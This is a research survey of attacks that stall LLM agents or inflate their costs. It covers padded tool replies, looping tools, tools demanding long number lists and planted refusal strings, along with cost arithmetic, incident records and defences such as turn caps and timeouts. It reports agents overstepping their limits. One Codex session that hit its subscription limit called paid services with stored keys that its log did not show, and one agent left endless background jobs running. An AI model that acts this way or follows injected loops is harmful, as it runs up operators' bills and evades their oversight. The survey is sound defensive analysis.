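This difference in visibility is supported mostly by argument rather than measurement. *Breaking Agents* reports measured detection rates, but only for the text of the attack. No study appears to have given operators the logs of blocked and hijacked teams and timed how long they took to notice each problem.

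A stall is easier to notice than to explain. The one clawtom described was obvious, but its cause was not. According to Zhang and colleagues, loops are among the most common agent failures even without an attack. An operator may therefore mistake an attack for an ordinary bug and restart the run.

Some availability attacks are much less visible. *OTora* (2026) studies attacks that degrade the service but keep the agent's answer correct, as the circular tools often did on science questions. Checking the answer will not reveal such an attack, and neither will counting identical calls if the agent varies its searches, as GPT-4o did in the LoopTrap example.

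### No availability defence among 41

Defences against prompt injection have focused on hijacking. Of the 41 defences that Wang and colleagues reviewed in their 2026 survey, all protected integrity and 17 also protected confidentiality, but none protected availability. They attribute this gap to the defences not tracking cost.

Another reason may be that most of these defences try to check whether an agent's action matches what the user wanted. One more search for evidence does match the client's request for a report. If a defence checks each action separately, the hundredth search can look as legitimate as the first.

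Some of the 41 defences may still help against blocking. A defence that keeps a model from following injected instructions could also keep it from following an instruction to repeat itself. SecAlign, one of the 41, reduced the effect of the blocker documents in Shafran and colleagues' tests. The survey's search terms probably also left out ordinary engineering measures such as timeouts and spending caps, just as they probably left out relevant work on attacks.

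Some defences, like the classifier in *AgentDojo* that aborted runs, could help an attacker who wants to stop work. Eight of the 41 defences check the context as a whole and reject the entire run if they find an injection. Only six can pick out the hostile segment or words, which might allow the agent to continue with the rest.

An and colleagues' results show that protection against hijacking does not reliably carry over. They tested a filter that keeps only the parts of each agent's message that are relevant to the user's task. On programming tasks, it changed the attacks' success rates as follows:

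| Team | Hijacking | Data theft | Disruption |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AutoGen | 93% → 8% | 54% → 0.2% | 96% → 83% |
| AgentVerse | 50% → 12% | 62% → 9% | 60% → 74% |
| MetaGPT | 79% → 0% | 60% → 10% | 80% → 7% |

A filter can delete an attacker's instruction, but it cannot do the work that a disrupted agent failed to do. That may explain the results for AutoGen and AgentVerse, but not why the same filter removed most of the disruption in MetaGPT, where agents have fixed roles in a software-development process.

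## What does a stalled team cost its operator?

An abandoned run costs the operator little, but if a team keeps searching or repeating a message, the operator pays for its retained history again on every call. The operator can estimate this expense with simple arithmetic. Delay, lost work and staff time are harder to price and can easily cost more.

### How retained history adds up

Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of $P$ tokens, and each call adds $T$ tokens to its history, counting both the model's output and the tool's reply. The first call sends $P$ tokens to the model, the second sends $P + T$, and the $n$th sends $P + (n-1)T$. Over $N$ calls, the total input is

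$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(P+(n-1)T\bigr) = NP + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T.$$

The first term grows in proportion to the number of calls, and the second grows roughly with the square of that number. With $P = 2{,}000$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the agent sends 20,000 tokens in 5 calls, 350,000 in 25 calls and 5.15 million in 100 calls. Going from 25 to 100 calls increases the input almost fifteenfold.

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues derive this formula and check the mechanism behind it on an agent running GPT-5.5. The agent had to find a document by reading three pages of search results. When the researchers added about 400 tokens of padding to the first tool reply only, each of the three later calls in one session contained just over 400 extra tokens. When they padded every reply, the excess rose from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens. The agent found the document in every session, so the padding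 could not be detected from its answer.

The formula assumes that the software keeps every message and that each call adds the same amount of text. The second term is smaller if the software summarises or deletes old messages, and larger if an attacker makes each reply longer than the last.

### Teams that share every message

In a team of $k$ agents that all read every message, each round adds $k$ messages to every agent's history. If each message has $m$ tokens, an agent in round $r$ rereads $km(r-1)$ tokens of old messages. Over $R$ rounds, the whole team rereads

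$$k \cdot km \cdot \frac{R(R-1)}{2} = k^2 m\,\frac{R(R-1)}{2}$$

tokens, and the starting prompts add another $kRP$.

Four agents that write 500-token messages for ten rounds reread 360,000 tokens in total. Eight agents reread 1.44 million, because twice as many agents each read twice as many messages.

A team arranged in a ring rereads fewer tokens, because each agent keeps only its own messages and those of one neighbour. The total is $kmR(R-1)$ tokens, which grows with $k$ instead of $k^2$. For ten agents, that is a fifth of the total for a team that shares everything. The report team is closer to a ring, although its notes and drafts are much longer than 500 tokens.

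The same formula gives a rough token count for a blocking message, which the CORBA experiments did not measure. If ten agents each post a 50-token message to the whole team every round, they reread 5,000 tokens of these messages in two rounds, while their 2,000-token starting prompts add 40,000. After 20 rounds, the messages account for 950,000 tokens and the prompts for 400,000. A short blocking message therefore adds little to the operator's bill unless the team keeps running.

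### One run at current prices

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Rereading text that the provider has recently processed and cached costs $0.20 per million tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the price of caching text for five minutes as 1.25 times the normal input price, which would be $10 per million tokens for this model if the same multiplier applies.

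In the best case, the software stores each new token once and reads it from the cache on every later call. The single-agent example then has these input costs:

| Calls | Input tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 20,000 | $0.16 | $0.06 |
| 25 | 350,000 | $2.80 | $0.32 |
| 100 | 5.15 million | $41.20 | $2.02 |

In the 100-call run, the software stores 101,000 tokens for $1.01 and reads 5.05 million tokens from the cache for another $1.01. Caching saves 95% of the input cost in this run but only about 60% in the five-call run, because a longer run contains more repeated text.

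Caching makes the other charges a larger share of the bill. If the model writes 200 of the 1,000 tokens that each call adds, its output costs $0.80 over 100 calls. Anthropic also charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, so one search per call would add $1 and bring the total to $3.82.

The caching discount depends on how soon each call follows the last. If every gap were longer than five minutes, the software would have to store the whole history again each time, and the input would cost $51.50, more than without caching. An attacker who controls a slow tool might be able to cause these delays, though 100 such calls would take more than eight hours.

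The input can grow only until it reaches the model's limit, which is up to a million tokens for recent Claude models. The example reaches a million tokens after about 1,000 calls. By then, the input has cost roughly $4,000 without caching or $110 with it, and the software must shorten the history or end the run.

### Bills under attack

Zhang and colleagues also measured what padded tool replies cost. Their main dataset has 243 runs on six model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large, Nemotron-120B and Qwen-3-235B. Several of these models date from 2024. In most versions of the attack, a tool returned extra text along with a reason for the agent to ask for more. To prolong the run or raise its cost, some versions changed the format of the padding, passed the agent between tools or started with small replies that grew later. One asked the model for long answers instead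 of padding its input.

Thirteen further runs on other models brought the number of runs with a listed price to 78, of which 69 were under attack and nine were harmless. The attacked runs cost $0.82 on average, and the harmless ones $0.014. The most expensive attacked run cost $3.404, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive harmless one. Of the 69 attacked runs, 51 cost more than $0.10, the threshold for one of the cost breakers in the study.

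Constant padding was the most expensive version, averaging $1.43 per run. A version whose replies grew on a fixed schedule had a median cost of $0.08 per run, although one run cost $1.37.

These figures show that attacked runs can be expensive, but they allow only a rough comparison with the harmless runs, which had a different task. The dollar amounts apply list prices to every token without cache discounts, so the operator might have paid less. They also exclude more than two-thirds of the attacked runs, which had no listed price.

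The cost depended heavily on how many turns the agent ran. Across 24 combinations of model and attack, the average number of turns correlated with the growth in input at 0.79. On Llama-3.3-70B, all nine runs with constant padding, the simplest attack, ended within two turns, so the attack had little time to add cost.

Even $3.40 is a small loss for one run, but the losses add up if a popular tool starts returning padded replies. At the study's averages, 10,000 affected runs a day would cost about $8,200 instead of $140.

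### Keeping, deleting or shortening the history

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling old tool replies: keeping them in full, deleting them, or replacing them with short summaries of facts that the software produced without calling a model. They ran 12 tasks of each of two kinds with models from two providers, Groq and Mistral, and this time included cache discounts.

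On tasks whose latest reply repeated the facts found so far, keeping the full history cost more than deleting it, by 22% on Groq and 36% on Mistral. It also cost more than using summaries, by 21% on Groq and 30% on Mistral. The median difference was only about a hundredth of a cent per run.

The saving in dollars was also smaller than the saving in tokens. On Groq, the full history used 38% more input than deletion but cost only 22% more. Cache discounts and the cost of output probably explain part of the gap.

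Deleting old replies often made the agent fail the other kind of task, which required facts from those replies. It completed only two of 12 such tasks with each provider, compared with at least ten when it had the full history or the summaries. An operator therefore cannot simply delete the history to avoid its cost.

### Why a ratio of 14,293 is not a 14,293-fold bill

The most striking number in *Persistent Billable State* is an input ratio of 14,293, from a Mistral-Large run with constant padding. Zhang and colleagues call this measure the cost amplification factor. If $p_i$ is the number of input tokens in call $i$, it equals

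$$\frac{p_1+p_2+\cdots+p_N}{p_1}.$$

The measure compares the whole run with its first call. It would equal the increase in the operator's bill only if the agent would otherwise have stopped after one call, all input were billed at the same rate, and output were free.

Any long run scores highly on this measure, even without an attack. The 100-call example has a ratio of 2,575 because its first call has 2,000 input tokens and the whole run has 5.15 million. If the starting prompt had only 100 tokens, the total would fall by less than 4%, but the ratio would rise to 49,600.

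In the study's harmless runs, the median ratio ranged from 1 for Qwen-3-235B to 55 for Nemotron-120B, and one GPT-4o run reached 209. On Llama-3.3-70B, the median was slightly lower under constant padding than without an attack.

A matched test gives a better estimate of what the padding itself costs. The harmless and attacked runs had the same task, each made exactly four calls, and all succeeded. Constant padding raised the cost by 25% on Groq and 31% on Mistral, after cache discounts. Scheduled padding raised it by 19% and 24%. A version that began with small replies did not change the cost on Mistral and cost 12% less than the harmless runs on Groq, perhaps because four calls gave the replies little time to grow.

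The 31% figure understates what a successful attacker could do, because it leaves out the extra calls that make these attacks expensive. But it has a sound baseline, unlike the ratio of 14,293. To find out how much an attack adds to the bill, an operator would need a test with the same task and price but no fixed number of calls.

### One attack design, in a simulator and in a working agent

Two studies tested nearly the same tool-based attack and reported very different amplification. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou and colleagues replaced an ordinary tool with one that had the same name and functions and eventually returned the same answer. The replacement divided each request into numbered stages and required the agent to write out a long list of numbers at every stage. If the agent shortened the list, the tool requested the full list again. A search program adjusted the tool's wording so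 that the agent would continue through the stages and still get the answer.

The experiments used six models, including Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral Large and Qwen-3-32B, on 464 queries from two collections of tool-use tasks. Amplification, relative to the average number of output tokens on the same queries with the original tool, ranged from 66 to 658 depending on the model and the collection. Agents went through the long procedure and still completed the task in 76% to 96% of cases. With the original tools, they completed 84% to 100% of tasks.

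The ratio of 658 comes from Mistral Large, which wrote 57,255 tokens per query under attack, the lowest attacked total in the study, and only 87 normally. ByteDance's Seed-32B wrote 85,037 tokens under attack but had the smallest ratio, 66, because its normal answers were much longer. At Fable 5.2's output price, the attack on Mistral Large would cost $2.29 per query and the attack on Seed-32B $3.40, so an operator who ranked them by ratio would get the order of their costs wrong.

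*Clawdrain* (Dong, Feng and Wang, 2026) put a version of this attack in an add-on for OpenClaw, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and a real billing account. When the user asked for the latest BBC headline, an ordinary add-on needed about 28,000 tokens of context to fetch it. Two versions of the attack used about 125,000 and 190,000 tokens and still delivered the headline. The paper reports amplification of roughly 6 and 7 times, but its own token counts give 4.5 for the first.

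Amplification was lower partly because the successful attacks in OpenClaw required lists of at most 1,000 numbers, while those in the simulator required up to 15,000. After making two mistakes in a 1,000-number list, the OpenClaw agent also wrote a short program to generate the numbers instead. Agents in the simulator had no tool for doing that.

The two studies also counted different tokens. *Clawdrain* counts all the context, including a large amount that OpenClaw sends even for a simple request, whereas *Beyond Max Tokens* counts only output. The successful attacks on OpenClaw raised output from about 425 tokens to 14,000, a 33-fold increase. Much of the apparent gap between the simulator and the working agent therefore comes from the choice of measure.

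In the run that used the most tokens, the agent stopped following the attack partway through. Dong and colleagues had doubled the length of the lists and added more stages, and the agent eventually decided that the add-on was faulty. It then tried the ordinary add-on, searched the web, stopped processes that had hung and tried again. After more than 11 minutes and 249,000 tokens, about nine times the baseline, it still had no headline. The 190,000-token run had taken less than two minutes. Each result seems to come from a single session, so the exact ratios may not repeat, but the longer run shows that an agent can use many tokens after it has stopped following the attacker.

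### What each figure divides by

The amplification figures in the literature measure different things:

| Study or test | Reported ratio | What it counts | Baseline |
|---|---:|---|---|
| *Persistent Billable State*, whole run | up to 14,293 | Input tokens | First call of the same run |
| *Persistent Billable State*, four calls | up to 1.31 | Cost after cache discounts | Harmless run of the same task |
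| *Persistent Billable State*, full history | 1.21 to 1.36 | Cost after cache discounts | Same task with deleted or summarised history |
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | 66 to 658 | Output tokens | Same queries with the original tool |
| *Clawdrain*, successful attacks | 6 to 7 | Context tokens | Same request with the ordinary add-on |
| *Clawdrain*, failed attack | about 9 | Context tokens | Same request with the ordinary add-on |
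| *Overthinking Loops in Agents* | up to 142 | All tokens | Same request without the looping tools |
| *LoopTrap* | 3.57 on average | Steps | Same task without injected text |

The table can't be used to rank the attacks by danger. Its third row compares ways of storing history, not an attacked run with a harmless one, and the other rows mix averages with maximums and come from runs with different limits. Token ratios are also a poor guide to cost unless they separate input, output and cached text, because Fable 5.2's output costs 200 times as much as text it reads from a cache.

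### Delay and shared capacity

An operator can lose time even when the token bill stays small. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou and colleagues attacked a guardrail shared by four agents, and a single check took over 12 minutes. The agents with harmless work waited 113 to 146 seconds, and the team's throughput fell by 23%. A 12-minute wait would also outlast a five-minute cache, so the operator could have to pay to store the whole history again on the next call.

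According to the paper, the attack increases a coding agent's guardrail time from 138 seconds to over 59 minutes per task. This looks like a projection rather than a timed run, because 138 seconds equals 15 actions at the normal 9.2 seconds each, and multiplying it by the attack's average token amplification of 25.9 gives just over 59 minutes. The real delay could differ, since time may not rise in proportion to tokens.

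One stalled agent may slow down unrelated users of the same model, but this is less certain. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, an ordinary workload on the same machines ran about half as fast during the attack. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects. When 50% to 75% of requests were attacks that make the model write very long answers, other users waited 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token, and later tokens came about 7% more slowly.

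Wang and colleagues attribute this resilience to continuous batching, in which the server starts a new request as soon as any running request finishes, so short requests don't have to wait for a long one. This protection weakens when the server runs out of memory for the text it is processing. An attack designed to fill that memory made users wait, on average, 20 to 280 times as long for the first token. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, the attack raised memory use from under 1% to between 35% and 74%, which may explain part of the larger slowdown.

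Agents that use the same account with a commercial model service also share its rate limit. Anthropic, for example, limits the number of requests according to the account's usage tier. If the report team shares an account with the operator's other agents, its loop can use up their allowance even when the provider's servers have spare capacity. None of these experiments measured that effect, but it would be easy to reproduce by running a loop and an ordinary workload on the same account.

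### Lost work and staff time

*Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a paper on defending tool-using agents, counts excess spending as harm even when the agent completes its task. A stalled team can instead spend almost nothing and finish no work. Anthropic's hosted agent service charges $0.08 per hour while a session is running and does not charge for idle time. A report team that waits all night for a refused agent may therefore miss the client's deadline while adding almost nothing to the bill.

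Failed runs also raise the average cost of finished ones. Suppose that a successful run costs $c$, a failed run costs $c_f$, and each run fails with probability $f$. If the operator keeps restarting the task until it succeeds, the average cost per finished task is

$$c+\frac{f}{1-f}\,c_f.$$

The token counts from OpenClaw give $c$ = 28,000 and $c_f$ = 249,000. If one run in ten fails, a finished task uses about 56,000 tokens on average, twice as many as it would without failures. The formula assumes that restarts are independent, so it underestimates token use if every restart reads the same poisoned page.

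Staff time may be the largest expense. The refusal that clawtom described took twelve hours to trace, though not necessarily twelve hours of continuous work. At an assumed $100 an hour for an engineer, two hours of investigation would cost about as much as 59 runs at the $3.404 maximum in *Persistent Billable State*. The attack studies did not measure how long people took to diagnose a stall, but for a small operator, a cheap attack that is hard to explain could easily do more damage than an expensive loop that a spending alert catches.

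### What the attacker spends

Few studies measured both the attacker's effort and the victim's loss. In *From Shield to Target*, producing an attack text for a code repository cost $0.46 with one method and $0.07 with another that reused patterns from an initial search. The victim loses a projected hour of guardrail time per task. A poisoned file can also delay every later agent that reads it, at no further cost to the attacker.

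The $0.07 excludes the initial search, the attacker's time and the work of getting the file into a repository that agents use. Zhou and colleagues also do not convert the victim's delay into dollars, so their figures do not give a ratio of the victim's cost to the attacker's.

Dong and colleagues wrote the attack on OpenClaw by hand, without a search program, and revised it twice. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the procedure without checking its purpose. An attacker would still have to get someone to install the add-on. *Persistent Billable State* does not estimate the cost of taking control of an approved tool's replies.

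An attacker who sends requests directly to a model service usually has to pay for them, unlike one who plants text for another operator's agent. Wang and colleagues therefore designed their memory-filling attack to use as few tokens as possible, and it cost 30% to 40% less than earlier attacks.

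## Do agent teams stall outside the laboratory?

Agents in ordinary use get stuck, and some spend a lot of money before anyone notices. The well-documented cases come from software faults, careless configuration or researchers' own tests. To confirm an attack on a team, investigators would have to find the planted text, show that it stalled the team, and establish that someone meant it to. The closest case to a confirmed attack is the refusal string left on a talk page, but it stopped a single scheduled agent, not a team.

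### Overruns without an attacker

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents ran over budget. Each comes from a public issue on GitHub, where users report faults in open-source software. They cover 21 projects, including LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI. Another 47 entries mostly record missing budget controls, or requests for them, without a reported loss. Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause:

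| Cause | Entries | Projects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs missing or wrong in the software's reports | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No budget control | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings silently ignored | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

None of these categories is an attack. The exact counts matter little, because a second person who sorted the same entries agreed with the first only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

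The delegation entries are the most relevant to teams. In a typical fault, one agent hands work to several others that share a budget. Each checks the balance before the others have spent anything, finds enough money, and goes ahead, so together they overspend.

Most of the known losses are modest. The largest loss in a single report was about $2,150. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lost $235 in four days when the software got stuck in a loop compressing its own history. Khan found no case in which a developer fixed a fault before it cost a user money, but the catalogue was unlikely to contain one because people rarely file reports when they haven't lost money.

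Khan chose the projects partly because their issue trackers mentioned overspending, so the catalogue shows that these failures recur but not how common they are. In a separate sample of 20 projects ranked by popularity, 12 had similar reports. That check was less careful. One person read the issues, often using only the title and first comment as evidence. Neither sample covers closed commercial products.

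Agent teams also loop in research settings. According to *Agents of Chaos*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) found circular exchanges and escalating token use across seven frameworks for building agent teams.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security company Cyera, lists 137 incidents in which agents did real damage. Its category for financial harm includes runaway bills and charges from infinite loops. The chart puts 10 incidents in that category, while the text puts 19. The category also includes trading losses, so neither number is a count of stalled agents.

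### Runaway bills in 2026

On June 25, 2026, users of OpenAI's Codex found that a single message could use up their whole allowance. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) followed the case in *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026). Codex's product lead first suggested that a system for preventing abuse had flagged accounts by mistake. Three days later, OpenAI blamed a combination of faults: automatic code reviews were running too often, tasks were splitting into extra subtasks, background jobs kept retrying, and the usage meter was miscounting. The abuse system was not among them, so even a company with full access to its own records had started with the wrong explanation.

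A user's account from the following month, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, describes a bill of $453 in one day. The user had divided a large image and video job among ten Codex sessions and told them to continue until it was done. When one session reached its subscription limit, it wrote a program that called paid services directly, using access keys stored in a configuration file. Codex's log showed none of these calls because separate programs had made them, so the session would have appeared to have stopped to an operator who checked only that log. The user found the calls on the billing dashboard.

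Another user, in a forum post titled *GPT-5.6*, reported 25,000 calls with no result. The user first wrote that 9.31 billion tokens had been billed, but later corrected this because 97.9% of them were cached text that the software had sent again. That still leaves about 196 million tokens. The user listed several oddities in the logs, including different versions of the software running at the same time, but could not identify the cause.

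A product's normal design is sometimes enough to cause a loop. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* examines one company's archive of 3,808 Codex sessions. Half of all the input tokens were consumed by just 52 sessions, about 1.4% of the total, which used a mode that keeps the agent working towards a goal. When the agent had to wait for something, the software restarted the model 0.03 seconds after each turn and required it to prove again that it was still waiting. For each check, the model reread hundreds of thousands of tokens. The share may be very different at other companies, but the behaviour closely resembles an induced loop.

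The evidence for a much larger bill is weaker. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case that Help Net Security reported from a document by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. In this case, which involved no attacker, an accounting agent at a financial company came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. The loop also disrupted live transactions.

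Those figures work out to more than four calls a second, at an average of $3.33 each. An agent that waits for each reply could hardly work that fast, so many calls probably ran at once. At Claude Fable 5.2's price for uncached input, $3.33 would buy more than 400,000 tokens, so either each call carried a very large context or the total included other paid services. Churchill's account does not give the model or the price per call, so the bill can't be compared directly with the costs measured in experiments.

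### A conversation that lasted nine days

*Agents of Chaos* comes closer to a field test than most experiments. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a small group of agents fail. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and had email, Discord, file storage and command-line access. People could also message agents they did not own.

The first apparent loop was a false alarm. Two agents kept answering each other, with a person prompting them every few messages, until their owner panicked and shut one of them down.

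The researchers then tried to produce a real loop. A researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to watch its files until nothing changed. Ash waited about three minutes, concluded that the files were stable, and stopped. The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of each check into the file it was watching, so that every check would create another change. Ash started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly described the waste but left the programs running.

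In another attempt, Ash contacted a second agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux began treating its own chat messages as if a copy of itself had sent them, but resolved the confusion after about six minutes and ended the conversation.

The longest exchange began when someone who owned neither agent told both to answer each other's messages with a comment and a further question. The agents continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. They also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and one of them, Flux, scheduled a recurring job with no end date to check for new messages.

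The researchers class this exchange as an attack because an outsider used up the owner's resources. The attack was staged, though, and the agents were correctly following an instruction that plainly asked for an endless conversation. They also had no other job at the time, so the test doesn't show how much useful work a similar loop would displace.

The 60,000 tokens would cost only $2.40 even if all of them were output at Fable 5.2's price, but the count probably leaves out the repeated reading of old messages. In *Clawdrain*, which used the same OpenClaw software, fetching a single headline took about 28,000 tokens of context. Nine days of conversation would probably need more than twice as much.

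Another test used persuasion to stop an agent named Ash. Ash had published six researchers' names without their consent. One of them rejected each remedy Ash offered and demanded a larger one, until Ash agreed to leave the chat server and told other users that it would no longer respond. It repeated the announcement more than a dozen times but kept answering when someone new wrote to it, because it had no way to mute incoming messages. Ash reversed its decision after a single message from its owner.

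The study's test of an overloaded mail server reveals less about agents. One researcher asked two agents to remember every conversation, which made their memory files grow, and then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each. The mail server stopped working. The agents had not warned their owner about the growing storage, but an ordinary mailbox with the same capacity might have filled up too.

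### Crashing popular agents

Deployed agents can also fail when they run out of memory or disk space. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes AgentDoS, a tool that looks for such weaknesses by fuzzing, a method that generates and varies inputs automatically until one causes a failure. AgentDoS first searches an agent's code for operations that store data, then checks whether the agent frees the data after one turn, at the end of a session, or never. A language model writes prompts to trigger each operation and revises them so that the agent uses more memory or disk space.

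The tool found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents. Fifteen of the flaws, all in AutoGPT, AgentScope and SuperAGI, have received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known security flaws. *CVE-2026-33235* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes a flaw of this general type. In versions of AutoGPT before 0.6.52, a feature for filling in text templates could exhaust the system's resources.

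Limits on a single session did not always help. One agent stopped each download after 30 seconds, which kept files to about 300 MB, and capped the number of turns per session. But it never deleted the files, so an attacker could keep opening new sessions and downloading more. It would take 34 downloads to fill a 10 GB disk, the default size in the tests. Another agent stored its chat history in memory without sending it back to the model. The history could grow until the program crashed without reaching the model's context limit, and a monitor that counted only tokens might not detect this.

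The experiment favoured the attacker in some ways. The agents ran GPT-4.1 on the minimum hardware their developers specified, and the researchers supplied files as large as 30 GB. A larger server would last longer. All 20 agents were web services whose users could send prompts directly, so the results do not show that text on a web page could trigger the same flaws. The study also did not test whether one agent's crash would stop a team.

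AgentDoS probably missed many flaws as well. Luo and colleagues say that it found 36 of 38, or 94.7%, but the 38 include only known flaws. Two of them came from a manual check of 103 of the roughly 2,000 operations that the tool had not flagged. At the same rate, the unchecked operations would contain about 37 more. An estimate based on two flaws is weak, but the check gives little reason to think that the tool found nearly everything.

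### Safeguards in public tool code

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public repositories of code for MCP servers and the connections to them, then audited a random sample of 95 in full. They looked for protective limits on the model's input size, context growth, repeated calls and total cost. Only 17 repositories enforced any of these limits. One limited total cost, and none had all four limits.

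The sample had 95 repositories, so the true share with at least one safeguard could plausibly be from 11% to 27%, and the share with a cost limit from about 0.2% to 6%. Even the upper figures are low, but they describe tool code, not complete agent systems.

A code audit misses any limit that the operator sets elsewhere, such as in the software that runs the agent, a gateway between the agent and the model, or the account with the model's provider. A tool server normally has no access to the operator's model bill, so the lack of a cost limit there is unsurprising. Zhang and colleagues argue that the application running the agent should enforce that limit. An audit also counts an abandoned repository the same as one that thousands of people use, and it doesn't show whether an operator has switched a safeguard off or set it too high to matter.

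The audit therefore shows that operators should not rely on tool servers to stop a runaway agent. It does not show that 82% of deployed agents are unprotected, and Zhang and colleagues do not estimate how often attackers exploit the gap.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

An accidental loop and an induced one can look the same in a log. If the log records only tool names and token counts, it may not show whether a malicious page or a faulty one caused the loop.

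Bayes' rule shows how much a log pattern $L$ should change an operator's opinion:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid L)}{P(\text{accident}\mid L)}
=
\frac{P(L\mid\text{attack})}{P(L\mid\text{accident})}
\cdot
\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{accident})}.$$

Saving what an agent read, as well as what it did, helps operators tell attacks from accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that one loop in 100 comes from an attack, and that attacks and accidents are equally likely to produce 50 similar searches. Finding those searches in the log leaves the chance of an attack at 1%. Suppose the log also shows that the agent fetched a page urging readers to keep searching, and that such pages appear in 80% of attacks and 4% of accidents. The chance of an attack then rises to about 17%.

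Errors can be as ambiguous as loops. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Quinn kept stopping partway through its answers with the message "An unknown error occurred". The model's provider was cutting off replies on politically sensitive subjects. An operator who saw only the message might suspect a network fault, a software bug or a planted refusal trigger.

If an agent repeatedly stalls with the suspicious text and finishes when the task is rerun without it, the text is probably the cause. This test does not establish intent, however. The corrupted value in Churchill's accounting case would give the same result, although nobody had put it there to cause harm.

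The same uncertainty affects public records of incidents. A user who sees an agent retrying endlessly will usually report a bug, so the retry loops in Khan's catalogue could include an unrecognised attack. The lack of a confirmed case would therefore be weak evidence that no attack has occurred.

An operator can use a limit on turns or spending to stop a loop without knowing whether it began with a planted page, a software fault or a badly worded goal. But an attacker who knows the limit, unlike a bug, may be able to adapt by spreading out the extra work to stay below it. The cause also matters when the operator restarts the task, because a planted page, unlike a temporary fault, will not clear by itself.

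## Which limits stop a runaway agent, and what do they break?

A limit counts calls, seconds, tokens or dollars and stops the run when the count gets too high, even if nobody knows why the agent is stuck. The choice of measure matters because an attack that looks small by one measure can be very large by another.

The limit has to be in software outside the model, since injected text could make a model ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues place it in the host, the application that runs the agent, because only the host has access to the task and the budget and controls whether the model is called again. When they reported their attacks to the maintainers of the MCP Python SDK, a toolkit for connecting programs to MCP tools, the maintainers closed the report on the grounds that the host is responsible for limiting what goes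 back to the model.

### Turn caps

A turn cap ends any attack that needs many model calls, including loops, false signals that work remains, and blocking messages that agents keep repeating. It does not stop an attack that makes the model write a very long output in one call.

Different software defines a turn differently. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents as a graph of steps, counts "super-steps". Steps that run in parallel share a super-step, while sequential steps use separate ones. According to LangChain's *Graph API overview*, which covers the JavaScript version, a run that exceeds the default limit of 25 super-steps fails with an error. An entry in LangChain's reference pages gives the same default.

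The number of super-steps can be much lower than the number of calls. A user called nirgi, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, described a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without reaching a limit of 50. A reply based on the source code explained that a round of tool calls uses one super-step, however many tools run in it. With one more super-step to start, an agent that makes $N$ model calls and uses tools after all but the last needs

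$$1 + N + (N-1) = 2N$$

super-steps. The user's run therefore needed about 34. The default of 25 allows 12 model calls in an agent of this kind but sets no limit on the number of tools called in each round.

Some additions to the agent also use super-steps. With one extra step at the start and another before every model call, a limit of 50 allows 16 model calls instead of 25. An operator who adds a safety check can therefore reduce the number of model calls the agent can make, even if the limit stays the same.

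Whether a limit stops a run can depend on the unit it counts. The LoopTrap run on ASEAN capitals took 24 steps. If each step consisted of a model call and a round of tools, the run would have needed about 48 super-steps, and LangGraph's default limit would have stopped it about halfway. A cap of 25 model calls would have let it finish.

An operator also has to check that the setting takes effect. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, a user called rkauf set a limit of 100 that worked on a local machine, but the hosted version still stopped at 25. The reference entry describes a component that rejects any value below 25, because a lower one would break valid runs, and falls back to another setting. An operator therefore can't set a tighter cap there.

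According to LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, complex graphs may reach the default recursion limit even when nothing is wrong, and its example raises the limit to 1,000. Copying that example would give an attacker 40 times as many super-steps as the default allows.

When LangGraph raises the error, the caller does not receive the work done so far. The reply to nirgi suggests three ways to keep it:

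- The software can pass on the state after each super-step, so the caller still has the last one.
- It can save checkpoints, from which the operator can resume the run with a higher limit.
- A separate cap on model or tool calls can end the run normally before LangGraph's own limit is reached.

The reply recommends setting the separate cap according to what the product needs and keeping LangGraph's limit at five to ten times the longest expected run, as a backstop. But a run that ends normally can hide the problem, because later software treats it as complete. In the report team, the writer could mistake half-finished notes for finished ones. Resuming from a checkpoint has a different drawback under attack, because the saved history probably contains the injected text.

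### Timeouts

A timeout limits the elapsed time of one step or of the whole run. It can end a step in which a tool has hung, a guardrail is reasoning at great length, or the model is writing a very long answer.

Temporal makes software that runs long jobs and retries failed steps. An example in Temporal's *LangGraph integration* allows each step up to three attempts of 30 seconds each. If a poisoned page delays the model every time, the step can take 90 seconds and start three model calls. The timeout also doesn't stop a loop of two-second steps, because each step finishes within the limit.

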